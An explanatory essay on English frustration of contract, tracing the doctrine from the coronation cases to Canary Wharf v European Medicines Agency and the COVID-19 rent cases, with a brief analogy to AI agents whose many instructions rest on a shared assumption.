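# Leases, Brexit and COVID-19: contract law when one event defeats many agreements, and its bearing on AI agents

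## Frustration, adjustment and events that hit many contracts at once

Frustration is the doctrine of English contract law that ends a contract when a later event, through no fault of either party, makes performance radically different from what the parties promised. Courts seldom apply it. The United Kingdom's departure from the European Union (Brexit) and the closures of the COVID-19 pandemic brought it back before them. In the High Court's *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (2019), the European Medicines Agency, the EU's medicines regulator, argued that Brexit would end its 25-year lease of a London headquarters. A year later the pandemic emptied shops whose tenants had signed leases assuming that customers could walk in. Each event removed an assumption that many contracts shared.

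AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's instructions with little supervision, may face a similar difficulty, since a single event can disprove an assumption on which thousands of instructions depend. Judges have long dealt with this problem in contracts, and their answers start from a case about a music hall that burned down.

### A burnt hall and a cancelled procession

Under the old English rule, an absolute promise was still binding when later events made it impossible to keep. In the House of Lords' decision in *National Carriers Ltd v Panalpina (Northern) Ltd* (1980), Lord Hailsham traced this rule to *Paradine v. Jane* (1647), a claim for rent that arose out of the civil war.

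*Taylor v Caldwell*, decided by the Queen's Bench in 1863, made the first large exception. The defendants had agreed to let the plaintiffs use the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall for concerts and fêtes on four days, at £100 a day. The hall burned down before the first concert, through nobody's fault, and the plaintiffs sued for what they had spent on advertising and preparation. The agreement contained no term about fire. Blackburn J reasoned that some contracts depend on the continued existence of a particular person or thing, and that both sides must have known this from the start. Examples are a contract with a painter who goes blind before completing a promised portrait, or the loan of a horse that dies before it is due back. The law reads into such contracts a condition that excuses performance if the person or thing is lost without the promisor's fault. The plaintiffs therefore owed no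 hire, and the defendants did not have to compensate them for their spending.

Forty years later, *Krell v. Henry* (1903) concerned rooms that were still usable after the reason for hiring them had gone. In June 1902 C. S. Henry agreed to pay £75 to use Paul Krell's flat in Pall Mall during the daytime on the 26th and 27th, and he paid £25 at once. A notice in the window had advertised the view of Edward VII's coronation processions, but the letters that made the contract did not mention them. The King fell ill, the processions did not pass on those days, and Henry refused to pay the other £50. Although Henry could still have used the flat, Vaughan Williams LJ held in the Court of Appeal that he owed nothing more, because both men had treated the processions as the foundation of the contract. A court could infer this from the surrounding circumstances even if the contract did not say so.

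Krell's barrister had reasonably objected that this would make the owner "an insurer of the hopes and expectations of the promisee". Vaughan Williams LJ answered with the example of a passenger who hires a cab to Epsom on Derby Day at a high price. If the race becomes impossible, the passenger must still pay, because any other cab would have done as well and the driver has no concern with the reason for the trip. The same court reasoned similarly in *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v. Hutton*, another case about the King's illness. Hutton had hired a boat to carry paying passengers to a naval review and around the fleet. When the review was cancelled, the court held him to the contract because selling tickets was his own venture and he bore the risk of poor sales.

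Marcus Smith J, the judge in the High Court case on the agency's lease, used these decisions to explain what he called a common purpose. This is a purpose that both parties share and that goes beyond the written terms, and its failure may frustrate the contract. Krell and Henry had a common purpose because both were dealing in a room with a view. The boat owner and Hutton were each trying to make money out of the day, so they did not share a purpose.

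### The modern tests

Judges now start from two formulations of the test for frustration. Lord Radcliffe gave the older one in the House of Lords' *Davis Contractors Ltd. v. Fareham Urban District Council* (1956). isurv's case summary, *Davis Contractors v Fareham Urban District Council*, reports that builders had agreed to build 78 houses in eight months for a lump sum but took 22 months because of a labour shortage. Lord Radcliffe held that frustration occurs when, without default of either party, an obligation has become incapable of performance because the new circumstances would make it "a thing radically different from that which was undertaken by the contract". He also put it more plainly: "It was not this that I promised to do." The builders lost because they were still building the houses they had promised, even though the work took nearly three times as long.

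Lord Simon gave a fuller test in *Panalpina*. An event must occur without default of either party, and the contract must make no sufficient provision for it. The event must also change the nature, "not merely the expense or onerousness", of the outstanding rights or obligations so much from what the parties could reasonably have contemplated at signing that it would be unjust to hold them to the literal words. The law then discharges both parties, releasing them from all further performance.

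Neither version rests on Blackburn J's implied condition. That idea is flawed because it requires a judge to guess what the parties would have agreed about something they never imagined. Lord Hailsham remarked of the parties in *Panalpina*, "I have not the least idea what they would have said". Marcus Smith J accepted that a close reading of the contract settles most disputes, but he held that even a careful contract may not cover an extreme event, and that the "radically different" test exists for those cases.

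In *The Super Servant Two* (1989), Bingham LJ set out five propositions that he considered beyond dispute, and they show how little room is left for frustration. The doctrine exists to relieve parties of the injustice of literal enforcement after a significant change of circumstances. Because it ends the contract, courts must keep it within very narrow limits. It takes effect at once and automatically. It must not result from the act or choice of the party who relies on it, and that party must be free of blame for the event.

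Under the third proposition, a judge who finds frustration is recognising that the contract has already ended, perhaps months before the hearing. The judge cannot release the tenant while holding the landlord to the bargain, or continue the lease on easier terms. A tenant who wanted only a year of lower rent would lose the premises. This all-or-nothing result helps explain the insistence on narrow limits.

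The last two propositions decided the case. A carrier had promised to move a drilling rig on one of two barges and had assigned the job to the *Super Servant Two*, which sank. According to the judgment on Trans-Lex, a collection of legal texts, the carrier had scheduled six voyages for one barge and seven for the other, and the lost barge sank on its third. The carrier could have used the surviving barge for the rig, though probably only by breaking promises to other customers. The court treated this as self-induced frustration, meaning that the party claiming frustration had caused the failure or could have lessened it. It refused to discharge the contract, whether or not the carrier had sensible business reasons for its choice. The Privy Council had reasoned the same way in *Maritime National Fish Ltd v. Ocean Trawlers Ltd* (1935), where a company with five trawlers received only three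 fishing licences and chose to leave a chartered trawler without one.

### Weighing the facts together

Under these tests, a judge must decide what counts as radically different. Rix LJ explained how to decide in the Court of Appeal case *Edwinton Commercial Corporation v Tsavliris Russ (Worldwide Salvage & Towage) Ltd* (2007), known as *The Sea Angel*. A salvage company had chartered a small tanker for up to 20 days, at $13,000 a day, to take oil off a wreck near Karachi. The tanker had finished the work and had about three days' sailing left when the port authority, which wanted security for its pollution costs, refused to let it leave. It stayed for 108 days, which comes to about $1.4 million of hire at the daily rate.

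The salvors argued that the charter had ended by mid-October 2003 because the actual and expected delay by then far exceeded the few days left on it. Rix LJ accepted that comparison only as a starting point. He called for a multi-factor approach, in which the judge considers the contract's terms and context, what both sides knew and assumed (above all about risk), the nature of the event, and what reasonable people could then expect of future performance.

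Several of these factors weighed against the salvors. The hirer bears the risk of delay under a time charter. Detention by a port was a known hazard of salvage, and the industry's standard terms dealt with it. The oil was already off the wreck, so the delay affected only who paid for it. Negotiation backed by a lawsuit might also free the ship, and eventually it did.

Rix LJ added that frustration may reverse the contract's allocation of risk as well as excuse the party in difficulty. Here, it would have made the shipowner bear the whole cost of the delay. He therefore used justice as a "reality check" on the result, while agreeing that it gives judges no general power to relieve hardship. He treated foreseeability as a matter of degree. Most events are foreseeable to some extent, and even an event that the contract mentions can frustrate it by lasting far longer than the parties provided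 for. When nobody knows how long an obstacle will last, the court takes a particular date and considers what reasonable people would have concluded then, looking back and ahead.

### Why leases are hard

This law is hard to apply to a lease, which is both a contract, with promises about rent and repairs, and an estate in land, a property right that lasts for the whole term. Falcon Chambers, a set of barristers, repeats Lord Browne-Wilkinson's description of a lease as a hybrid of contract and property. A tenant who has bought fifteen years of a building arguably has what he paid for as long as the building stands, even if it is of little use to him.

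Lord Russell took that view in the *Cricklewood* case of 1945. *Agreements to Transfer Interests in Land*, a chapter on the Canadian law, quotes his reason that, whatever happened, "the estate and the land would still be vested in the tenant". *Frustration of Leases*, a law review note, counts two of the five judges as thinking that frustration could apply to a lease, two as thinking that it could not, and one as giving no opinion. The question stayed open until *Panalpina*, where the House of Lords held by a majority that frustration can end a lease and the tenant's estate with it. Robertson summed up the new position in the subtitle of *Frustrated Leases* as "No to never, but rarely if ever". The tenant in *Panalpina* had lost vehicle access to a warehouse for some 20 months of a ten-year term, and still had to pay the rent.

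The property objection still applies in a weaker form. A tenant, like a buyer, usually takes on the risk that the premises will become less useful, and any given interruption takes up a smaller share of a longer lease. *Krell* is of limited help to a tenant because Vaughan Williams LJ stressed that Henry had only a licence to use the rooms for one purpose, not a lease.

Many tenants in a crisis want the contract to continue on adjusted terms, such as a lower rent. English frustration does not provide this, but German law can, through its doctrine of the basis of the contract, meaning the circumstances that both sides assumed and on which the agreement rests. Marcus Smith J did imagine an adjusted price when he discussed the coronation cases, but he used it as a test for frustration. If a lower price would have left neither side with a complaint, as with the Epsom cab, the parties had no common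 purpose to frustrate and one of them had made a bad bargain. In *Krell*, no reduction would have brought back the view. On this reasoning, frustration excludes the claims that a rent cut would best cure. After frustration discharges a contract, the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943 lets English courts order some repayment for money and benefits that have already changed hands, but it does not keep the contract running.

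### One event and ten leases

In discussing the coronation cases, Marcus Smith J quoted the contract scholar Treitel's observation that people had made many contracts in anticipation of the day, for rooms and for seats on stands. One illness defeated the expectation behind all of them, and Brexit and the pandemic repeated this pattern on a larger scale. Mass premise failure is a convenient name for one event defeating the same assumption in many agreements or instructions at once. The name describes a situation and does not determine the legal result. Rix LJ's list of factors does not include the number of other contracts affected, and the same illness released Henry from his contract but left Hutton bound by his.

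Two other things often accompany mass premise failure but are distinct from it. One is a correlated response, in which many parties act similarly on the same event, so that their errors do not cancel out. Suppose that a public order closes a street of ten shops for six months. All ten leases were made on the assumption that customers could come in, and the order defeats that assumption for all of them at once, which is mass premise failure. Now suppose that all ten tenants withhold the next quarter's rent because they have read the same template letter. This is a correlated response. If the letter is wrong about the law, all ten tenants make the same mistake, and the landlord loses the whole street's rent at once. The closure does not make this inevitable, since six of the tenants might have paid. A false rumour could also lead all ten to withhold rent while every shop stayed open.

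Trouble can also spread from one party to the next. The landlord, short of rent, misses a loan payment and can no longer pay the firm that maintains the flats above the shops. The firm suffers because the landlord failed to pay, although the order did not directly affect the maintenance contract. A landlord with larger savings would have kept paying it. In *The Super Servant Two*, the carrier's other customers faced this sort of risk when a barge that some of them had never booked sank.

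The ten leases may still have little in common apart from the order. A florist's lease has fifteen years left, so the closure takes one-thirtieth of the remaining term. A toy seller leased a unit for only the four months before Christmas, and the order covers all four. The café's lease suspends rent whenever a public authority shuts the premises. Rent cesser clauses, which suspend rent in stated events, usually cover only physical damage by an insured risk, such as fire. A bookseller still fills online orders from the stockroom and loses perhaps a third of her sales.

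Under the English tests, the florist has almost no case for discharge. The café hardly needs discharge, because its lease already provides for the closure. The toy seller has the strongest claim of the four, though a judge would still ask whether the landlord had let the unit for a Christmas shop or had only charged a higher rent because it was Christmas. The bookseller can still use her stockroom, and lower takings alone would not meet Lord Simon's test.

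## Canary Wharf v European Medicines Agency: is the event Brexit, or a tenant having to leave?

In the imagined street of ten shops, everybody would agree that the event was the order closing them. In *Canary Wharf v. EMA*, how to describe the event was open to argument, and much of the case depends on the answer. The European Medicines Agency described it as the United Kingdom's withdrawal from the EU, which neither side had contemplated when the agency committed itself to the building. Marcus Smith J ultimately described it as a tenant having to leave its offices, which the lease dealt with at length.

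### The building and the letter

The offices at 25–30 Churchill Place did not exist when Canary Wharf and the European Medicines Agency began negotiating. The High Court found that Canary Wharf would not have built them without a large tenant committed in advance. The agency committed by agreement on 5 August 2011. The lease followed in October 2014 and runs for 25 years, to 30 June 2039. The agency took the space up to the tenth floor. About 30,000 delegates visited it each year, so it put in a conference centre and an unusually large restaurant.

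The agency had asked for a break clause, a term that lets a tenant end a lease early, and the landlord refused. The agency received an inducement worth more than £40 million for taking the space, which went towards fitting out the offices. According to paragraph 224, a break clause would have significantly affected that package. In April 2011 the agency told the EU's budgetary authorities that the lease would last 25 years with no break. The EU bodies involved examined both points, and the European Parliament gave a favourable opinion that June.

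On 2 August 2017, after the referendum and the government's formal notice of withdrawal, the agency wrote to the landlord about Brexit, saying that "we will be treating that event as a frustration of the Lease". The agency estimated that it still owed about £500 million. The landlord thought the uncertainty was bad for its business and its lenders, and did not want to wait for exit day. It asked the court for a declaration, a binding statement of the parties' legal position, that neither Brexit nor the agency's relocation would frustrate the lease. Marcus Smith J heard the case over nine days in January 2019 and gave judgment on 20 February, five weeks before the United Kingdom was due to leave.

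### Judging an event in advance

The judge therefore had to decide, before the UK's withdrawal had happened, whether it would end the lease. The agency argued that only withdrawal itself would frustrate the lease, not the referendum or the notice. In February 2019 nobody knew what form withdrawal would take.

Paragraph 15 lists five possibilities. The UK might leave on 29 March without an agreement, leave later without one, leave under the agreement negotiated in November 2018, leave under some other agreement, or cancel its notice and stay. The judge tested the agency's claim against departure without an agreement, but stressed that he was making no prediction. This was the harshest case, so a lease that survived it would probably survive the others.

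The judge then checked his answer against the negotiated agreement, which made frustration even harder to establish because it would have kept EU law in force for a transition period and provided for the agency's move. He declined to speculate about an agreement that did not yet exist. This method saved effort only because the agency lost. If leaving without an agreement had frustrated the lease, the judge would have had to ask separately whether leaving with one did too. The United Kingdom left on 31 January 2020 under a revised agreement, after the parties had settled.

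### Could the agency still use its lease?

The agency's main argument was supervening illegality, which means that a change after the contract was made has made it unlawful to perform. An EU body has only the powers that EU law gives it. The agency argued that it would have no power to keep its headquarters in London, sublet the building or even pay the rent once the United Kingdom was outside the EU.

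The agency's governing regulation gives it the widest legal capacity "in all Member States", which the agency read as giving it no capacity to deal with property elsewhere. Marcus Smith J called that reading far-fetched. The EU's Court of Justice had already held that the European Commission could sue American cigarette manufacturers in a New York court, although the treaty article on legal capacity mentions only member states. If the EU could sue abroad, he saw no reason why it could not dispose of property there. The agency also claimed that subletting would make it a commercial landlord, which was outside its functions. On that view, an agency that chose to move out of its offices would lose the power to sublet them.

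The judge found no legal rule requiring an EU agency to have its headquarters inside the EU. He accepted that the EU would be extremely unlikely to put one anywhere else, because it would lose control over the agency's immunities and because member states value the prestige and the visitors. But he treated these as reasons of policy, and noted that the United Nations ran its Geneva office for some 56 years before Switzerland joined. He held with "complete confidence" that the agency could continue to perform the lease (paragraph 160). Brexit would weaken its immunities, because the British authorities could then change them, but would not make occupation impossible.

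Even if the judge was wrong and EU law did forbid the agency to use the building, English law governed the lease, and English law generally disregards illegality under foreign law. One exception covers a contract that has to be performed in a country where performance has become illegal, but this lease was to be performed in London. In paragraph 189 the judge refused to add an exception for the law under which a party was created. English courts use that law to decide whether a foreign body had the power to make a contract, but not to release the body from a contract already made. Otherwise, a government could free its agencies from English contracts by rewriting their powers.

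The agency replied that EU law was not foreign, since an Act of 1972 had made it part of English law. That was true in January 2019, but the agency's whole case was based on the United Kingdom having left the EU, and the judge held that he had to assess the agency's powers on the same basis. Leaving, which had supposedly removed those powers, would also have made the rules about them foreign law.

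### The Austrian tenant's flat

A wartime case, *London and Northern Estates Company v. Schlesinger* (1916), explains why the agency had denied that it had the power to sublet. Before the First World War, the company had let a flat at Westcliff-on-Sea to an Austrian for three years. He could assign the lease or sublet with the company's consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold. The war made him an enemy alien, and a government order barred enemy aliens from living in the area. When the company sued for unpaid rent, the tenant argued that the order had frustrated the lease.

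Avory and Lush JJ held the tenant to his lease. The order stopped him living in the flat, but he could still sublet it, perhaps at a profit, or lend it to friends. Lush J added that the tenant's estate in land was unaffected. Marcus Smith J doubted that this additional reason had survived *Panalpina*, but he kept the main one and stated it as a general requirement in paragraph 195: illegality frustrates a contract only if it removes all or substantially all of the benefit that one party receives.

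This rule is harsh on someone who rented a flat to live in. In the passages that Marcus Smith J quoted, the two judges treated the right to sublet as valuable without asking whether anybody wanted a seaside flat in wartime. The right may also be worth less when many neighbours try to sublet at once.

To escape *Schlesinger*, the agency had to show that it could not occupy the building, share it with another EU body, assign the lease or sublet. In paragraphs 197 to 199 the judge accepted that Brexit would have frustrated the lease if EU law had barred every use and English law took account of that bar. This would have been so even if the agency could still lawfully pay the rent, and even with 20 years of the lease left and the building still standing. The agency failed at this stage because it still had ways to use the property.

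### Whose doing was it?

Marcus Smith J held that the agency would have lost even if it had won all of these points, because the frustration would have been self-induced. He first illustrated this with *Schlesinger*, where the Austrian might have obtained an exemption from the order. Neither judge in that case discussed this, but Marcus Smith J thought that failing to seek an available exemption would be "a major pointer away from frustration".

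The agency's counsel argued that the court should ignore anything done before the frustrating event, because these cases would otherwise become too complicated. The judge pointed to the two cases about barges and fishing licences, in which the companies had made the choices that defeated their claims before the event. He said the court should consider all the parties' options, including any that the party claiming frustration had closed off.

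In November 2018 the EU adopted a regulation moving the agency to Amsterdam. The regulation set deadlines for the new premises and required the Dutch authorities to report on progress every three months, but it made no arrangements for winding down the London office. The EU could have included some. Article 119 of the negotiated withdrawal agreement, for example, continued the agency's existing arrangements with the United Kingdom until the agency had moved. If the agency lacked the power to deal with its old building, the EU could have given it that power.

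The difficulty is that the agency does not make EU law. The judge had himself quoted Griffiths LJ's explanation that a frustrating event is one the parties cannot control. In paragraph 206 he replied that the agency could not rely on the regulation as what forced it to leave and also treat the regulation's contents as irrelevant. He considered the agency "in its constitutional context within the European Union".

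This reply does not show that the agency chose anything. A tenant can consistently complain that a law forced it out and that somebody else drafted the law badly. The judge thought *R v. Reilly* (1934) was perhaps the closest case on its facts. Legislation had abolished a Canadian public office, and the Privy Council held that this discharged the office-holder's contract, so the Crown owed him no damages. The passage the judge quoted does not treat the legislation as the Crown's own choice. It is hard to see why an EU regulation should count as the choice of an agency that had no part in passing it. One answer might be that EU bodies had scrutinised the original lease and so were closely involved in the bargain. The result does not depend on self-inducement, which was the judge's third line of reasoning on illegality.

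### From Brexit to a departure

The agency's alternative case was that Brexit had frustrated a common purpose of providing it with a permanent headquarters. This argument was stronger at the outset, because the judge accepted that nobody in August 2011 could have been expected to plan for Brexit. Two professors, Tim Bale and Will Jennings, had prepared reports on how people discussed withdrawal before that date, to help him avoid hindsight. Any member state had a legal right to leave, and Britain's relations with the EU had sometimes been turbulent, but the mainstream debate was about the terms of British membership. A lawyer at the agency's solicitors gave evidence that the firm first considered Brexit in property deals in 2016. In paragraphs 215 and 216, the judge found that Brexit had been foreseeable only as a theoretical possibility, and he drew no inference from its absence from the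 lease.

He still rejected the claim. His argument, mostly in paragraphs 239 to 248, can be broken into these steps:

1. A risk that the lease places on one party stays there, unless some common purpose beyond the lease has failed.
2. What happened to the agency was an involuntary departure from its offices, for reasons outside its control.
3. The parties could foresee that something might force the agency out over 25 years, even if they could not foresee what.
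4. The lease provided for the agency's complete departure and made no distinction between reasons for leaving.
5. The two sides had no common purpose beyond the lease.
6. The agency's remaining obligations are therefore the ones it promised to perform.

The lease's terms on assigning and subletting (its alienation provisions) support the claim that it covered departure. The agency could assign the whole lease or sublet the whole building space. The landlord could refuse a new tenant that had sovereign immunity or did not meet a page-and-a-half definition of financial soundness. If the new tenant was not an EU body, the landlord could also make the agency guarantee the new tenant's obligations. If the agency could find nobody suitable, it would keep the premises and go on paying. The judge accepted that these terms were onerous and inferred that the landlord had taken the risk of the agency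 leaving more seriously than the agency had.

The judge found that the two sides did not share a common purpose. The agency wanted purpose-built offices at a low rent with a flexible term, and the landlord wanted a high, steady income for a long time. The landlord agreed to the agency's special features because they did not make the building less attractive to later tenants. The lease limited the premises to offices and a few related activities, but did not require the agency to use them as its headquarters. The judge contrasted this with the common purpose in *Krell v. Henry*, and with some American saloon leases from before Prohibition that had closely prescribed the tenant's use.

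The weakest step in the judge's reasoning is his description of the event as a departure. He warned in paragraph 212 that people can describe the same change of circumstances in several ways, and he called foreseeability a slippery concept for that reason. In paragraph 234 he wrote that the supervening event was the United Kingdom's withdrawal from the EU, but in paragraph 248 he described it as "in reality" the agency's involuntary departure. The parties did not foresee Brexit and the lease does not mention it, whereas a tenant having to leave is an ordinary risk of a long lease, and the contract covers it at length.

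A broad enough description of the event would defeat almost any claim of frustration. If Henry is described as a man who no longer wanted a room, he should have paid for it. But a narrow enough description would save almost any claim, because no contract mentions every detail of what later goes wrong. A judge therefore needs a reason for choosing one description over another.

Marcus Smith J relied on the wording of the alienation provisions. If the EU had moved the agency to another country because a new member state had joined, the lease would plainly have applied, and the agency would have had to find a new tenant or keep paying rent. The agency could win only if the lease treated a departure caused by Brexit differently, and nothing in it did.

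However, a contract term does not always apply to every event its wording covers. In *Baily v. De Crespigny* (1869), another case cited in the judgment, a landlord had promised that neither he nor anyone who took over his neighbouring land would build on it. A railway company then acquired the land under a statute and built a station there. The promise was worded broadly enough to cover this, but the court did not hold the landlord to it because the parties had not had such an event in mind. The agency could similarly argue that it agreed to the subletting terms in case it outgrew its offices, without considering that the host country might leave the EU.

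The agency could have protected itself without thinking of Brexit. The landlord in *Baily* could not have bound the railway company by any term, since the statute compelled him to give up the land, but a break clause works whatever the tenant's reason for leaving. The agency asked for one, failed to get it, and signed a lease with a large inducement instead. This justifies describing the event broadly, as a tenant having to leave, more convincingly than foreseeability does.

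The same reasoning suggests when "departure" would be too broad a description. If a new law had closed the whole building to everybody, the tenant would still have had to leave, but "departure" would omit the fact that nobody else could move in. The alienation provisions would then have been useless, much as they were in the situation the judge assumed in paragraphs 197 to 199. Brexit forced out one occupier but left others free to take its place. If it had also emptied the neighbouring offices, a sublease would have fetched less, but on the judge's reasoning about the coronation cases, a fall in price would not have frustrated the lease.

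### Rent for two headquarters

The agency also argued that it could not afford two buildings. Paragraph 231 sets out evidence from Nerimantas Steikunas, who was responsible for the agency's administration and finance. The London rent and service charges were about €19.1 million in 2016 and €17.7 million in 2017, roughly 17% and 14% of the staff budget. The agency expected its Amsterdam building to cost about €13.6 million in 2020, its first full year there. Steikunas compared the extra cost to losing a substantial part of the workforce, every year until 2039.

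The judge did not accept that the agency would necessarily have to pay both rents out of its existing budget. The EU had examined and approved the cost of the London lease in 2011. The Amsterdam rent was the new expense, and the EU must have known when it ordered the move that somebody would have to pay it. In paragraph 249 he called this a clear case of self-induced frustration.

That conclusion again treats the agency and the EU as one, since the judge had accepted that the EU imposed the move on the agency. Even without that conclusion, the affordability argument was weak, because Lord Simon's test excludes a change that merely makes a contract more expensive. The argument was also hard to reconcile with the agency's claim that Brexit would make paying the London rent unlawful, because if the agency could not lawfully pay that rent, it would not have to pay two rents.

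In considering whether the result was just, the judge recognised that the agency faced an unexpected hardship. But the landlord needed the rent to finance the building, and had negotiated terms to protect itself if the agency left. Someone had to find a new occupier and bear the loss if none would pay as much. The lease put that risk on the agency, and frustration would have moved it to the landlord.

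### The sublease to WeWork

The agency appealed. Its property adviser had been looking since late 2017 for a tenant to take over all the space, and one appeared before the appeal was decided. Wilberforce's *Landmark dispute between Canary Wharf Group and European Medicines Agency is settled* (2019) carried the EMA's announcement on 5 July, less than five months after the judgment. The agency had reached an agreement with the landlord and sublet all 284,704 square feet to WeWork, a shared-office company, until the EMA's own lease ends in June 2039. According to EGi's *EMA ends legal dispute with Canary Wharf Group after WeWork sublet*, the agency was to withdraw its appeal. Because of the settlement, no higher court ruled on the judge's description of the event.

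Subletting to WeWork under the alienation provisions helped the agency only while WeWork paid, because the agency still owed rent to its landlord. WeWork went bankrupt and, according to Estates Gazette's *EU faces £450m bill for former Canary Wharf HQ*, stopped paying rent on 1 January 2024 but continued to pay service charges. The Irish Times' *EU faces potential €450mn post-Brexit bill on empty London offices* (2024) reported that the agency had told EU lawmakers it needed €30 million a year for rent and bills until it found a new occupant.

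The headline figure of €450 million is what the agency would pay if nobody else contributed for more than 15 years. CoStar's *WeWork and EU Drugs Regulator in Talks Over Major Canary Wharf Sublease* reported that WeWork was still open in the building and that the two sides were renegotiating. At the same €30 million a year, the agency could have had at most about €405 million left to pay at the start of 2026, less whatever it could recover from WeWork or another occupier. These figures show how large a risk the agency had taken on, but they do not settle whether the judgment was right, because the court had to consider how the parties had allocated risk in 2011.

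### The missing reference and other Brexit tenants

Blackmore (2019), in *Brexit frustration takes centre stage*, questioned whether the judge should have decided the extent of the agency's powers himself or made a preliminary reference, the procedure by which a national court puts a question of EU law to the Court of Justice. The agency had argued that he had to make a reference before ruling against it, because a mistake would force an EU body to act beyond its powers. The judge also quoted an English authority that advised courts to refer a question critical to the decision if they had any real doubt about it.

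Marcus Smith J replied that the question was a one-off and was not critical, because he would also consider what followed if the agency was right about EU law. His reply is largely convincing, because even if the agency had won completely in the Court of Justice, it would still have faced two obstacles in English law, the rule about foreign illegality and the finding of self-inducement. An appeal court would have had to reject both before the missing reference could matter to the illegality claim. The finding of self-inducement is open to doubt, so his reply depends mainly on the rule about foreign illegality.

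When he refused the reference, the judge said that the immense importance of Brexit did not make every legal question arising from it important. Lawyers disagreed about how widely his decision would apply. Lalone and Payne, in *Brexit Frustration*, described it as one of the first UK cases on the commercial effects of leaving the EU. Clifford Chance's *Brexit will not frustrate the European Medicines Agency's lease at Canary Wharf* (2019) predicted that it would discourage similar claims, though the firm had acted for the landlord. Mishcon de Reya's *Canary Wharf v European Medicines Agency* pointed out that the opposite result would have affected other landlords with European tenants. Bishop & Sewell's *Landlord wins in Canary Wharf Brexit case* (2019), however, considered that the decision did not apply widely to other private parties.

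Both views are partly right. Few tenants could have argued that EU law had taken away their legal powers, but the reasoning about departure applies to many more, because many commercial tenants have some right to assign or sublet. A French bank that moved its London staff to Paris after Brexit would have had a weaker case than the agency, because it would have had the same difficulty over its lease and no argument about its powers. The judge noted in paragraph 215 that a post-referendum contract's failure to mention Brexit might be relevant to who bore the risk, so the best claims would have come from contracts made before the referendum.

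A company with a short hiring could have had a stronger case. Suppose that in 2014 it had hired a London hall for one week in 2021, for a conference that only an EU member state could host, with no right to let anyone else use the hall. If the owner had also agreed to the hiring on the basis that the conference would take place, the company could have argued that both sides had a common purpose and that Brexit had defeated it. Unlike the agency, the company could not have sublet, and its case would have been much more like Henry's.

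## Temporary closure in the English and American rent cases

Brexit forced the European Medicines Agency out of London for good, whereas a cinema that closed in March 2020 could expect to reopen eventually. The cinema's loss was smaller, and frustration is a less suitable remedy for it. If a judge finds frustration three months into a closure, the lease ends and the tenant loses the later years in which it could have used the premises. If the judge waits until the closure is over, the tenant has its premises back and there is little reason to end the lease.

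The tenant in *Panalpina* lost vehicle access to its warehouse for about 20 months of a 120-month term, or one-sixth of it. The law lords took the loss of use seriously. In passages quoted by Falcon Chambers, Lord Simon said the tenant had bargained for the use of a warehouse, not for a term of years. Lord Wilberforce asked why, when a tenant's purpose had failed, it should be an answer "to say that he has an estate if that estate is unusable and unsaleable". But the tenant could still use the warehouse normally for the other five-sixths of the term, and it had to keep paying rent.

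Two barristers who had acted for a landlord in the pandemic cases wrote in the Falcon Chambers article that they knew of no reported case by 2022 in which a court had held that frustration had ended a lease. Lord Hailsham had hoped that the lack of such cases would deter litigants eager to make legal history.

### Eighteen months of a fifteen-year lease

The pandemic made the same calculation necessary for many leases at once. In *Bank of New York Mellon (International) Ltd & Ors v Cine-UK Ltd* (2021), Dagnall, a High Court master, decided claims for unpaid rent against three tenants. Cine-UK had a multiplex cinema in Bristol, Mecca Bingo had a bingo hall in Dagenham and Sports Direct had a shop in Blackpool. All three had to close to the public in late March 2020. Their landlords asked for summary judgment, which a court can give without a trial when a defence has no real prospect of success.

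Dagnall heard the claims together to avoid inconsistent results. Both sides accepted that similar disputes were arising over very many other premises. The tenants thought questions of such wide importance needed a full trial, but the landlords wanted a quick answer because landlords, investors and tenants all had to know whether rent was payable. Dagnall decided the questions without a full trial, since the parties agreed on nearly all the facts and had argued the law for four days.

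When Dagnall gave judgment in April 2021, nobody knew how long the restrictions would last. The government planned to lift them by mid-June but had postponed such dates before. He used 18 months as a working figure. The table compares that figure with each lease, using the dates in paragraph 36 of his judgment.

| Premises | Full term | 18 months as a share of the full term | Time left in March 2020 | 18 months as a share of the time left |
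|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol cinema | 35 years from May 1999 | 4% | about 14 years | 11% |
| Dagenham bingo hall | 15 years from September 2017 | 10% | about 12.5 years | 12% |
| Blackpool shop | 15 years from October 2007 | 10% | about 2.5 years | 60% |

All three closures took up a smaller share of the full term than the one-sixth (17%) that was not enough to frustrate the lease in *Panalpina*. The Blackpool closure took up a much larger share of the time left than the other two. The Bristol share is higher if one counts only the time left until Cine-UK could end its lease, after 25 years, since 18 months was more than a third of that time.

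The time left on the contract, which Rix LJ took as a starting point in *The Sea Angel*, is the more sensible comparison when a party asks to be released from future obligations. But other facts would have counted against Sports Direct. Its shop could open for a time from July 2020, and again from 12 April 2021. The Landlord and Tenant Act 1954 also gave all three tenants a right, subject to some exceptions, to renew their leases at a market rent, so Sports Direct's interest in the shop would not necessarily end when its lease ran out in October 2022.

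If frustration had ended its lease, a tenant would have escaped the rent but lost its premises and its remaining term. The parties agreed that it would also have lost its right to renew. None of the three tenants argued that frustration had ended its lease. Only Deltic Group, which leased nightclubs in Kingston and Uxbridge, had argued this, and it settled in December 2020. Falcon Chambers reports that Dagnall discussed Deltic's argument anyway and rejected it.

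### A closed building that nothing had damaged

The three tenants wanted to keep their leases but stop paying rent for a while, so they relied first on their rent cesser clauses. Each clause suspended the rent if an insured risk damaged or destroyed the premises and made them unfit for use. The landlords had bought a policy that covered infectious disease, so everyone accepted that COVID-19 was an insured risk, but the parties disputed the meaning of "damage".

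The tenants argued that damage need not be physical, since people say, for example, that a road closure has damaged a shop. They also noted that two of the leases listed strikes among the insured risks, and a strike usually closes a building without breaking anything. Dagnall himself raised the further difficulty that a tenant would stop paying rent if an insured risk damaged the building's wiring and cut off the electricity, but would have to keep paying if a strike by power workers cut it off, even though the building would have no power in either case.

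He still decided for the landlords. The clauses paired damage with destruction, and the surrounding terms dealt with rebuilding and reinstatement. He thought even a strike could cause physical damage, through violence on a picket line or neglected maintenance. He also noted that businesses had long been able to buy business interruption insurance, which covers turnover lost when a firm cannot trade. It was therefore commercially sensible for a lease to stop the rent after a fire and leave the tenant to insure against other interruptions.

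The bingo hall's clause came closest to covering the closure. It applied to premises "incapable of lawful occupation or use", which fairly described the hall in April 2020, but only where damage had caused this. Dagnall remarked that none of the tenants had really made separate points about the wording of its own lease.

Chief Master Marsh decided *Commerz Real v TFS Stores*, a landlord's claim against another retailer, six days before Dagnall gave judgment. Dagnall had already circulated his judgment in draft. He noted that Marsh had rejected the argument about non-physical damage in a very short paragraph, and he considered the two decisions fully consistent.

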